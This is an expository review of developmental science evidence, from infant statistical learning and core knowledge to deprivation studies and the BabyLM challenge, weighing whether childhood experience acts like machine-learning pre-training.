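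*The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports that babies under five months, and older ones who couldn't yet crawl, already had brain regions that responded more to scenes than to other pictures. Babies therefore don't need to move around by themselves to develop these responses. If they need any experience of scenes at all, a few weeks of looking is enough.

### Two minutes of speech

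Speech has few reliable pauses between words, so a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether babies could do this from the order of the syllables alone. Eight-month-olds listened for two minutes to a monotone stream of four invented three-syllable words, repeated in random order without pauses. Within a word, the syllables always came in the same order. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could come next, so each possible next syllable had a probability of one in three.

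The babies then heard either the invented words or "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another. They listened to the part-words for about 7.6 seconds and the invented words for about 6.8, which suggests that the part-words were less familiar.

Two minutes is enough because the problem is statistically easy for a learner who is already comparing the right possibilities. Suppose a baby is working out whether one syllable always follows another or follows it a third of the time. If both possibilities start out equally likely, each repetition of the pair triples the odds in favour of "always", so after five repetitions they are 243 to 1. Each word occurred 45 times in the stream, which is far more than the baby would need to tell the two possibilities apart.

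The hard part of statistical learning is knowing which patterns to track, since a baby could track how often syllables rhyme, how every fourth syllable relates to the first, and so on without end. In *Statistical learning*, Aslin and Saffran (2025) say that evolution or earlier learning must limit the possibilities for this kind of learning to work efficiently. They also describe how one step prepares the next, as a baby first learns which syllables go together and, once it knows some words, can begin to learn which words go together. This is like the developmental pre-training account on a small scale.

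Eight-month-olds have already heard about four million words, if they hear speech at the average rate researchers recorded in the homes of two-year-olds. Newborns are a stricter test of whether quick learning depends on experience. In *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, researchers recorded the brain activity of sleeping newborns while syllables played to them. The babies' brains picked up recurring pairs of syllables and, when the syllables were random, recurring pairs of voices. Newborns have heard muffled speech in the womb, but they have hardly had time to learn how to learn. So this learning mechanism is probably inherited, and it works on more than language.

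When the 1996 experiment came out, Bates and Elman welcomed it as proof that babies can learn. How easily they learn is less certain. Black and Bergmann pooled later experiments in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation* and found a small effect in those that closely followed the original design. Across all the studies in which babies could use these probabilities, the effect was not statistically significant.

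### A rule that did not replicate

A rule is harder to learn than a list of familiar sounds, because it applies to sounds the learner has never heard. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues let seven-month-olds listen for two minutes to three-syllable sentences that followed one pattern. Some heard sentences like "ga ti ga", in which the last syllable repeats the first, and others heard sentences like "ga ti ti". The test sentences used new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 babies listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before. The average was 9.0 seconds, against 6.3 for the familiar pattern. Because the test syllables were new, the probabilities that Saffran and colleagues' babies used could not explain this result.

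Many researchers took the result to mean that babies are born able to learn abstract rules, which would count against the view that such abilities take years to build. But the result has not replicated well. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 babies between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories, using new syllables chosen to be easy to tell apart. Thirty of the 31 samples gave no evidence of rule learning, and age made no difference. The final version of the paper, which analysed 650 of the babies, found strong evidence of no effect. An earlier attempt with the original recordings and 96 seven-month-olds had also failed.

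Babies might learn a rule without showing it in where they look, because those who have learned a pattern may prefer either what is familiar or what is new, and the two preferences could cancel out. Dozens of smaller studies also reported success, though small studies that fail are less likely to be published. The safest conclusion for now is that two minutes of listening does not reliably teach a seven-month-old an abstract pattern. The evidence for very early rule learning therefore no longer weighs much against developmental pre-training.

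### Objects and numbers

A different challenge is that babies seem to know some things already. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that people inherit a few systems of core knowledge that guide later learning. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* discusses such systems for objects, places, number, people as agents, and people as social beings.

The evidence on what babies know about objects comes largely from measuring how long they look at things. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies were bored, they saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap where the block had been. They looked longer at the two pieces, as though they had assumed the rod continued behind the block.

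It is unclear whether newborns see a partly hidden rod as one object. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues found that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had taken the two visible ends for separate things. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues later got the opposite result using flickering motion, which newborns may see more easily. The ability might be present at birth but hidden by poor eyesight, or it might develop during the first two months.

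The case for an inherited prior is stronger for number. In a 2009 study, Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of either 4 or 12 sounds while showing them pictures of 4 or 12 objects. The babies, who were about two days old on average, looked longer when the numbers matched. They had heard sounds before birth but had seen hardly anything, so they had almost no chance to learn to match a number of sounds to a number of objects.

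This sense of number is crude and improves with age. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12, and by about ten months they can tell 8 from 12. Children learn exact numbers much later and more slowly, and whatever they inherit doesn't make the number words easy to learn. A child who can recite "one, two, three" typically learns what "one" means, then takes months to learn "two" and months more to learn "three". At around three and a half to four, the child works out how counting gives the size of a set.

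If babies have innate core knowledge, people don't acquire all their priors during their lives. They would still learn most of what they know about cups, doors, roads and jokes from experience. Core knowledge might also explain how babies learn anything useful from a confusing stream of images, because a learner who already expects separate, lasting objects has far fewer possibilities to consider. *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) responds to 25 commentaries, and some commentators questioned where such early knowledge comes from.

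Researchers in this field have drawn wrong conclusions from looking times and small samples before. In one well-known type of experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber and another hinder it, then usually reached for the helper, which suggested an early moral sense. When many laboratories ran the experiment together for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), only about half the babies chose the helper. The effect must be weaker than researchers had thought, or absent, or slower to develop. Researchers have not tested every claim about core knowledge on this scale.

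### Learning words

Children are known for learning words from very few examples. In the best-known experiment, by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett in 1978, a nursery teacher casually asked three- and four-year-olds to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one", when the other tray was olive green. About a week later, many of the children remembered something about the word, for instance that it named a colour or that olive wasn't quite green. Most took much longer to learn its full meaning. Researchers call the quick first step fast mapping.

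The children already knew the other words in the sentence, what trays and colours were, and that someone who rejects the blue tray is distinguishing trays by colour, so they had only two trays to choose between. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom found that three- and four-year-olds could remember a new object's name a month after hearing it a few times. They were about as good at remembering that someone's uncle had given the object as a present, so the skill is not specific to words.

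Younger children are worse at this, as the developmental account predicts. In 2008 Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, then asked for one of them using a name the children didn't know. The children usually picked the unfamiliar object, but five minutes later they had forgotten its name unless the experimenter had held it up and named it for them.

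Vocabulary also grows slowly at first. According to parents' reports, a typical American child says fewer than ten words at twelve months, about 300 at two years and more than 500 at two and a half. Jeremy Anglin estimated in 1993 that children in their first year of school recognise about 10,000 words. At the average rate in the recorded homes, a child hears about 12.6 million words by the age of two and 25 million more by the age of six. That is 42,000 words heard for each word learned in the first two years, and about 2,600 in the next four.

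This comparison mixes words that children say with words they recognise, which exaggerates the improvement. But the two rates would be equal only if two-year-olds understood more than 3,000 words, and they understand far fewer.

Accelerating vocabulary growth does not prove that children become better learners, however. Bob McMurray showed in 2007 that it will happen even if a child's ability to learn never changes, as long as children learn many words at once and most words are fairly hard. If a word takes a thousand hearings to learn, say, a child hears "dog" often enough in the first year and "giraffe" perhaps only in the fourth. Meanwhile the child makes progress on all the less common words, and then learns many of them at about the same time.

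Fast mapping is better evidence that learning improves with age, because children of every age get the same few examples. But memory also matures between two and four, which could explain some of the improvement. The training that taught toddlers to attend to shape best separates the effect of experience from that of maturation, because the trained and untrained children were the same age.

### Recognising things from poor pictures

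Children recognise familiar objects well from an early age. In 2023 Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with adults and neural networks. Each picture belonged to one of 16 categories, such as bears or bicycles, and some were distorted or covered in random specks. The four- to six-year-olds handled the distortions better than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on far larger image collections could match human performance, but Huber and colleagues estimated that children had needed much less data.

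They also tested pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Children mostly identified the pictures by shape, as adults do, while networks tended to use texture.

In 2025, Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues found that even three-year-olds could recognise objects from outlines shown for a tenth of a second, including when parts of the outline were missing or distorted. The models they tested did worse, and matched the children only after training on more examples than a child could have experienced.

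These results are mainly about lifetime data efficiency. At the rate Cusack and colleagues assume for babies, a five-year-old has seen about 6.6 million new objects, or five times the number of photographs in ImageNet. This gives the child an advantage over a network trained on ImageNet, but not over networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Children also see objects move and turn, and pick them up, which photographs do not allow. This might teach them to rely on shape, because a cup's outline changes predictably as it turns while the light on its surface shifts.

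Neither experiment measured how quickly children learn something new, since the children already knew the categories. The results show that by age three or four, children have the visual knowledge that later learning would draw on. If so, much of the pre-training for vision is over before school begins, and any theory that people learn new objects quickly because of decades of visual experience must explain why preschoolers do so well.

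### When knowing less helps

If people acquire their priors through experience, children should sometimes learn better than adults, because a strong prior slows learning when it is wrong for the task.

Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues found such a case in 2014. They showed four- and five-year-olds and adults a machine that lit up when certain blocks, called blickets, were on top of it. For some participants, one blicket was enough, while for others the machine needed two blickets together, which is unusual for a machine. Everyone then saw new blocks. Block D did nothing on its own three times in a row, but D and F together made the machine light up.

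Someone who thinks the machine needs only one blicket will conclude that F is a blicket and D isn't, while someone who has learned that it needs two will conclude that both are. Children who had seen the two-blicket machine usually concluded that both were blickets, but most adults who had seen the same evidence still did not count D as one. Children who had seen the one-blicket machine rejected D, so the children weren't simply calling everything a blicket.

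A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen if adults and children both reason correctly but start from different priors. Suppose the evidence is 30 times more probable if the machine needs two blickets than if it needs one. An adult who has used thousands of switches might start out thinking the one-blicket rule 99 times more likely, and would end up giving the two-blicket rule a 23% probability. A child who started out thinking the one-blicket rule only four times more likely would end up giving the two-blicket rule 88%.

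Alison Gopnik, who worked on the experiment, has a different explanation. She compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method that starts with large random steps and gradually makes smaller ones, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre answer. On this view, children consider strange ideas because they search more widely, not only because they know less. Cusack and colleagues regard Gopnik's theory as similar to theirs, since in both an apparently unproductive early period has later benefits, but hers doesn't involve a change from one kind of learning to another.

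In their first year, babies become better at the distinctions they need and begin to lose others. In 2002 Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found that six-month-olds could tell individual monkeys' faces apart, while nine-month-olds and adults could only do this with human faces. Janet Werker and Richard Tees found a similar loss for speech in 1984. Nearly all the English-learning babies they tested at six to eight months could distinguish two Hindi consonants that sound alike to English-speaking adults, but by ten to twelve months hardly any could.

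### Starting a second language early or late

Learning a second language is an everyday example of both effects. Catherine Snow and Marian Hoefnagel-Höhle studied English speakers of different ages who had moved to the Netherlands, testing their Dutch three times in their first year. The 12- to 15-year-olds and adults progressed fastest in the first few months. By the end of the year, the 8- to 10-year-olds and the 12- to 15-year-olds were ahead. The 3- to 5-year-olds had the lowest scores on every test.

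Older learners also do better in the classroom. Carmen Muñoz's project in Barcelona compared pupils who had started English at eight with pupils who had started at eleven. With the same number of lessons, the later starters were ahead on most tests, even after more than 700 hours.

The developmental account predicts this. A twelve-year-old can read, knows what a past tense is for, and can ask what a word means, while a three-year-old has to learn some of those things along with the new language. Older children are also better at taking tests, which may account for part of their lead.

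But over many years the younger starters overtake the older ones. In 1989 Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport tested the English grammar of 46 Chinese and Korean speakers who had arrived in the United States between the ages of 3 and 39. Those who arrived before seven did as well as native speakers, and scores fell steadily with age of arrival up to the mid-teens. In 2018 Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker analysed about 670,000 people's results on an online grammar quiz. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays roughly constant until about 17 and then drops, and that people need to start by about 10 to 12 to reach a native level. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found a sharp drop only for some kinds of learner and a more gradual decline for the rest.

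Adults lose their early lead over children in learning a second language, so the speed of learning must depend on more than the amount of experience. One explanation is that the first language is a prior that helps at the start, when any knowledge of how languages work is useful, but later interferes with learning the details that differ, such as sounds and word endings. Another is that the brain becomes less able to change with age. Adults may also get less practice, since a child who moves abroad spends all day at school in the new language while a parent may go on speaking the old one at home. Deaf people who meet their first language late are a better test of the effect of age, because they have no earlier language to interfere with their learning.

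## People and animals whose early experience was missing or altered

Some people grew up without a kind of experience that most children have. They include deaf people who started their first language late, people who were born blind and gained their sight years later, and people who spent their early childhood in orphanages. Researchers can't deprive children of language or sight to study the effects, so these cases are the closest thing to an experiment on development. If early experience works like pre-training, these people should be slower to learn whatever the missing experience would have prepared them for.

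Slow learning can have different causes, however. People may only lack knowledge, in which case they should catch up once they get the experience, as any beginner would. Or they may lack a learning ability that other children gain through practice, such as the toddlers' habit of applying a new name to things of the same shape. They would then need more examples than other people for each new thing they learn in that area. Both causes fit the idea that early experience supplies a prior.

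Hunger and constant stress can harm a child's brain and hold back development, whatever the child has learned. Experience can also come too late. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for about three months. Afterwards the kittens were almost blind in that eye, though the eye itself was healthy. Adult cats could still see normally after a longer closure. Researchers call a stage when the brain needs a particular experience a sensitive period. The effects of missing a sensitive period show that experience matters, but they are not what most people have in mind when they compare childhood to pre-training, which engineers can do at any time.

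### A first language learned late

Children who grow up without language have usually suffered in other ways too. Victor, a boy found living wild in France, was about 12 when the physician Jean Itard began trying to teach him French, and he never learned it. Genie, an American girl who lived in isolation until she was 13, learned some English but could not keep it up as an adult. Mayberry (2010), in *Early Language Acquisition and Adult Language Ability*, warns against drawing conclusions from such cases because the children also lacked food and affection.

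Many deaf children grow up in loving families but still miss out on language. More than 90% of all deaf children have hearing parents, and lip-reading doesn't show enough for a child to learn to speak, because most speech sounds form inside the mouth. Some of these children first encounter sign language when they start school, or later if their first school teaches only through speech.

McGill University's *New language learning linked to early language experience* (2002) describes a study of 58 adults in which Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi tested whether early experience of one language helps people learn another. One part of the study compared two groups of deaf people who had learned American Sign Language (ASL) at school between the ages of 9 and 15 and had used it for more than 20 years. Those who were born hearing and had learned to speak before they became deaf were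 good at ASL, while those who were born deaf and had little early experience of any language did poorly.

The other part tested English in people who had started learning it at school between the ages of 4 and 13 and had over a dozen years of practice. Deaf people who had signed since infancy did about as well as hearing people who had first learned another spoken language. Deaf people with little early language again did poorly, so an early language helped whether it was signed or spoken. ASL and English have no sounds in common and quite different grammars, so whatever carried over must have been more general, perhaps an understanding of how words combine to say who did what to whom.

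In an earlier study, *First-Language Acquisition After Childhood Differs From Second-Language Acquisition*, Mayberry (1993) tested four groups of nine deaf adults. All had used ASL for at least 20 years, and the average was about 50. They watched and repeated eight complex ASL sentences, each 12 to 15 signs long. The table shows how much of each sentence they got right.

| Group | Age when they began ASL | Signs repeated exactly | Phrases of the right type in the right order |
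|---|---|---|---|
| ASL from infancy | 0–3 | 72% | 71% |
| ASL as a first language, in childhood | 5–8 | 56% | 53% |
| ASL as a first language, late | 9–13 | 56% | 47% |
| ASL as a second language, late, after English | 9–15 | 56% | 69% |

The late learners of ASL who already knew English did not repeat more signs exactly than the late learners with no earlier language, but they kept the sentence structure almost as well as people who had signed since infancy. They also did better than people who had begun ASL at five to eight without an earlier language. If age alone decided the outcome, the younger starters should have done better.

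The groups also made different kinds of mistake. People who had signed from infancy, and those who already knew English, mostly replaced a sign with one of similar meaning, such as "younger" for "older". The late learners with no earlier language were about as likely to choose a sign that only looked similar as one with a similar meaning. People who choose signs that only look similar are copying signs without following the sentence. For example, the ASL signs for "and" and "sleep" differ only in where the signer makes them, and one person in another of Mayberry's studies turned a sentence about eating turkey and potato into "turkey sleep potato".

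These studies tested adults after decades of practice, so they show that people without an early language reach a lower level, but not whether they learn more slowly. The best evidence on speed comes from a few teenagers. Naja Ferjan Ramirez, Amy Lieberman and Mayberry followed three who began ASL at about 14 with little or no earlier language. They learned words faster than infants do and soon began to put two signs together. After one to two years, their vocabularies resembled those of young children. But late starters seem to stop improving early. Two others, who began ASL at 12 and 13, still had serious trouble understanding sentences seven years later. Adults who had little or no language before 12, and about ten years of ASL since, could follow simple sentences but did little better than guessing on complex ones.

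A lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, since decades of daily conversation should have supplied it. The teenagers learned words faster than babies, and the adults in one of the English experiments had normal nonverbal IQs, so these people had not lost a general ability to learn. They seem to have missed something specific to the structure of language. Either they never acquired a skill that makes grammar learnable, or a sensitive period ended before they could use it. The results fit both explanations, which may be the same thing in practice.

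Stress is a less likely cause. The adults who became deaf late had survived meningitis, measles or encephalitis in childhood, which could only have put them at a disadvantage, yet they did well. But nobody assigned children to these groups at random, and a child without language also misses much of what other people teach through it, both in school and in everyday conversation. The benefit of early language may therefore include much general knowledge learned through it.

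### Seeing for the first time at twelve

Blindness removes a different part of early experience, and some blind children later gain sight. Project Prakash has looked for children with treatable blindness in India since 2005. Many were born with cataracts, which cloud the lens, and remained blind because their families were too poor or lived too far from a hospital. By 2013 the project had operated on more than 400 children, according to *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* (Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013).

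The project let researchers test a question that William Molyneux put to the philosopher John Locke in 1688. If a man born blind could tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then suddenly gained his sight, would he know which was which by looking? In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of surgery. The children felt a large, simple toy shape and then had to pick it out by eye from two shapes. They were right 58% of the time, little better than guessing. They scored 98% when they felt both the first shape and the two choices, and 92% when they saw them all.

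Three of the children retook the test with new shapes, one after five days, one after seven days and one after almost five months. They had received no training, but they were now right about 80% of the time, Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reported. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone said the children were "not starting from zero". They already knew a lot about shapes from touch and needed only to connect that knowledge to what they saw. This looks like transfer from years of earlier experience, although five children are a small sample.

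Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argues that the children may not have seen the shapes well enough at first to match them to what they had felt. Matching two pictures requires only spotting the same corner or edge in both, which is easier than seeing a solid object. If poor vision was the problem, the children's eyesight improved during that week, and they might always have been able to match touch to sight. Held and colleagues considered this possibility but thought it unlikely, because other newly sighted patients had taken many months to learn to pick out separate objects in a scene.

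According to Sinha and colleagues, movement is crucial to this slower kind of learning. Newly sighted people first use motion to work out which parts of a scene belong together, then learn clues that also work in still pictures. Their brains can still learn a great deal about seeing, even after two decades of blindness. Blindness leaves some other skills fully intact. When two objects weigh the same, people usually feel that the smaller one is heavier, and *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* reports that this was equally true of seven people born with cataracts, who had been blind for 13 years on average.

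Other deficits last. After surgery, the five children in Held and colleagues' test still saw many times less sharply than normal. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* describes children whom ordinary schools would not accept because they still saw poorly and had never used print.

Even a short gap in early vision can have permanent effects. In 2001 Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues tested people who had cataracts removed at two to six months old. More than nine years after surgery, they could tell faces apart by the shape of the eyes or mouth but were very bad at noticing differences in the spacing between those features. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day misses 600 to 1,800 hours of seeing in two to six months, but gets more than 40,000 over the next nine years. If the people tested had only lacked knowledge of faces, they would have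 had plenty of time to acquire it.

This suggests a sensitive period. Neural networks can have sensitive periods too, so having one doesn't by itself make childhood unlike pre-training. In 2019 Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the blurred stage lasted too long, the networks never became as accurate as those trained on sharp pictures from the start. So a network trained in an ordinary way can lose some of its ability to change because of what it has already learned.

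### Monkeys that had never seen a face

The cataract patients had missed all visual experience, so their trouble with faces could have come from poor vision in general. Researchers can control more precisely what animals see, as they have with newly hatched chicks, and several groups have raised monkeys that could see everything except faces.

In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported an experiment in which carers wore masks while raising infant Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys first saw photographs, they preferred to look at human and monkey faces rather than objects, and they could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. They remained good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen but had great difficulty with the other kind. *Face processing in animal models* interprets these results as evidence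 that monkeys inherit a rough idea of a face, which experience then refines. It also cites similar findings from three-week-old rhesus macaques.

Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues came to a different conclusion in 2017. They also wore masks while raising rhesus macaques, and scanned the monkeys' brains. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that after a year these monkeys had no brain regions specialised for faces, although they had normal ones for hands, bodies and scenes. Seeing faces later did not make up for this. Unlike normally raised monkeys, they did not look at faces more than at other things, and they tended to look at hands.

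In both experiments, experience shaped how monkeys saw faces, but the results conflict on whether a monkey that has never seen a face finds faces interesting. The studies differed in species, ages and tests, and both used few animals, so the conflict remains unresolved.

The monkeys' ability to tell faces apart is easier to explain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from a network's training data. The network could still tell faces apart without significant difficulty, presumably because the features it had learned from other objects were good enough. Sugita's monkeys may also have relied on features learned from other objects. But the network developed some units that responded mainly to faces, though they were less specialised than usual. Arcaro and colleagues found no regions that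 responded mainly to faces in their monkeys.

Evidence from blind people also complicates the conclusion that a brain needs to see faces to develop regions for them. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues gave people born blind 3D-printed models to feel. The region that sighted people use to recognise faces responded more to models of faces than to other objects. These people had presumably touched a few faces, but far fewer than a sighted person sees. Inherited connections seem to determine roughly where a face region can develop, but some experience of faces, through any sense, may be needed to produce one.

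### Children in Romanian orphanages

Institutional care deprives children of many things at once. In the worst institutions, a few carers look after many children on a strict schedule, leave them alone for long periods and hardly talk to them. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* lists the usual consequences, including stunted growth, behavioural problems and poorer thinking skills than in children raised in families.

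Most studies can't show that the institution caused these problems, because the children who leave for a family may be the healthier ones. Only the Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned children to foster care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions at an average age of 22 months, excluding those with genetic syndromes or signs of damage from alcohol before birth. They drew names from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families that the project had trained. The other half received the usual care, and the project did not prevent them from leaving the institutions later. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their families, served as a comparison.

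Charles Nelson and colleagues published the first results in 2007. The table gives average scores on tests where 100 is normal. The rows for age at placement include only children who went to foster care.

| Group | Score at 3½ years | Score at 4½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 77 | 73 |
| Foster care | 86 | 81 |
| Placed before 18 months | 94 | 85 |
| Placed at 18–24 months | 89 | 87 |
| Placed at 24–30 months | 80 | 78 |
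| Placed after 30 months | 80 | 72 |
| Always lived with family | 103 | 109 |

Foster care raised scores by eight or nine points, which closed about a third of the gap with the family-raised children at age three and a half and about a fifth at four and a half. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues found in 2022 that at 18 the foster group still scored about nine points higher than the usual-care group. Many of the children in usual care eventually moved to families, according to *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, and some foster placements broke down, so the true effect of family care may be larger.

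Children who moved before the age of two did best. This might indicate a sensitive period, but the researchers randomly chose only which children would move, not when. Children who moved later had spent longer in an institution, so either the amount of deprivation or its timing could explain their lower scores. These groups were also small, with roughly 9 to 22 children in each.

It is harder to say what the children had missed. Foster parents provided conversation, toys and outings, which would count as pre-training, but they also provided affection and safety. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children* reports that neglect left children more vulnerable to later stress and that better care partly protected them. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care and the security of a child's attachment to a carer accounted for part of the gain in IQ. So stress probably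 did some of the harm, and poor nutrition may have too. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* describes adults whom British families had adopted as children from Romanian orphanages. Their brains were structurally abnormal, which partly explained their lower IQs. Children who catch up in height do not necessarily catch up in thinking.

As with extra schooling, higher IQ scores don't show that the children learned new things more quickly. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* comes closer to testing this. When the Bucharest children were about 12, researchers tested how well they learned associations, such as which choice usually brings a reward. The results suggested that early deprivation causes worse learning. The task requires no special knowledge, so this is a loss of ability rather than of knowledge.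 But stress could also damage this ability, so the trial shows that early care affects learning, but not that a lack of information is the reason.

### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual. He argues that people born blind, and deafblind people, are nonetheless "basically just as smart and competent" as others, except where the missing sense matters directly. He takes this as evidence against explanations of human intelligence that rely on the abundance of what we see and hear.

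If people's errors fell with more data as a network's often do, with a power of −0.2, a blind person who got only 1% of the usual data would make 2.5 times as many errors as a sighted person at everything. Blind people show no such general deficit, which is a strong argument against measuring experience in bits.

A deaf child who grows up without language is far more likely than a blind child to have lasting difficulty in learning, even though the words the deaf child misses contain far less information than the blind child loses in vision. The 76 million words that an average child hears by the age of twelve contain about 50 megabytes, at four bits per token, whereas the optic nerves deliver about 300 terabytes, or about six million times as much. The deaf child also misses other sounds, but deaf children who sign from infancy miss those too and learn language normally. The effect on learning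 depends on the kind of experience, and the number of bits is a very poor guide to it.

The hypothesis doesn't require sight. A blind child handles objects, falls over, hears footsteps approach, takes part in conversations and asks questions. Most of what a new task requires, such as knowing that objects persist, that people have reasons for what they do and that instructions come in steps, can be learned without vision. Blindness does seem to make a difference early on. Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, about two years old on average, with those of sighted children. The blind children were roughly half a year behind, though they knew much the same kinds of words. We would expect this if vision were a useful source of early knowledge but not the only one.

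Deafblind people are a harder case to interpret. Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so she had more than a year of ordinary experience, including speech. Her teacher began spelling words into her hand when she was six. Children born deafblind often have other disabilities, and *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* describes their risk of growing up without full access to a language as even more alarming than that of deaf children. Those who do well have usually had someone teach them through touch. Byrnes's claim may be true of them, but they do not show that people can do without early experience in general.

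People who can see but have less access to language show that vision doesn't replace it. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* tested whether deaf adults in Nicaragua understood that another person can believe something untrue. Five of them had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language as children, when it was just emerging and had few words for ideas such as "believe" and "know". These five had done poorly on the same kind of test ten years earlier, and they had not improved despite another decade of watching and dealing with other people. The group is small, but that experience didn't teach them what children with a full language usually learn by about the age of five.

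Inherited priors can explain blind people's abilities at least as easily as early experience can. If evolution supplied most of our knowledge of objects and people, losing one sense would do little harm. But inheritance alone can't explain why deaf children with no early language do so badly, since they presumably inherit as much as anyone else.

Blind people are a bigger problem for explanations of lifetime data efficiency. Blind children learn to talk, and later to reason and to learn from explanations, without hearing vastly more words than other children, so visual experience can't be what makes up for the few words they hear. If experience does make up the difference for them, it has to come through touch, movement, sound and other people's replies, which together supply only a tiny part of the data in LeCun's calculation.

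## Machines trained on the experience of a child or a newborn animal

Besides studying people who missed part of an ordinary childhood, researchers can train a machine on a child's experience and see how much it learns. If the machine learns less than the child, the gap roughly measures what experience alone does not supply.

The measure is too large whenever the machine gets less experience than the child did, and every recording leaves something out. It can also be too small if engineers build in knowledge that a child has to acquire, or give the machine an easier test. Interpreting it therefore requires knowing what went into the machine and how researchers tested it.

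### A child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest that began with a *Call for Papers* by Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023). Entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or on no more than 10 million. An average child hears somewhat fewer than 100 million words by the age of twelve, and hears 10 million in about nineteen months. The organisers supply text, which in 2025 contained about 29 million words of transcribed conversation with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Wikipedia in simple English and 9 million from other conversations. Entrants can use different text within the same limit.

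A child hears most sentences once, whereas engineers usually train a network on the same data many times. Entrants in 2024 who made more passes over the data did better, so since 2025 the organisers have limited entrants to about ten passes. A model in the larger division can still process a billion words, counting repeats.

The main test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the first three rounds of the contest in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model got 81% of the pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. One person gets close to 90%, and the pooled answers of a group get 96%. Charpentier, Choshen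 and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some of that year's entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on vastly more text. A network that starts from random weights can therefore learn most of this grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

The models do much worse on constructions that children master but seldom hear. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who had heard only simple sentences could just as well conclude that the first "is" always moves. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky have long argued from such cases that children inherit some knowledge of grammar. An ordinary language model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. On questions in particular, the models hardly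 did better than guessing, even after 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor confirmed the linguists' argument, and that a different network or a richer input might well succeed.

The models also learned little about the world. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge where random guessing scores 50%, the 2025 entries scored below 60%.

For the 2025 tests, the organisers wanted the models to learn each task in context, to avoid fine-tuning, but models of this size could not reliably do so. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 25 to 50 times as many words as the average child hears by the age of twelve. The organisers had to keep fine-tuning the models on up to 10,000 examples per task, and the models still did worse than people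 on those tasks.

So a network trained on about as many words as a child hears can learn much of the grammar without gaining the ability to learn from a few examples, which is the ability the developmental account most needs experience to provide. Training on more words may not be the only way to provide it. Lake and Baroni's much smaller network learned in context because its training consisted entirely of small tasks that it had to solve from examples. A child's day may contain more practice of this kind than a transcript of that day does.

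### Making the training more like childhood

Most of the winning methods in BabyLM changed the network or what it had to predict. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. In 2025, the language-task winner in the 100-million-word division learned to restore text with many words missing, and the winner in the 10-million-word division focused on hiding the words that were hardest for it to predict. Progress was slow, as the 100-million-word winner averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT, and the 10-million-word winner beat GPT-BERT by only 58.3 to 57.3.

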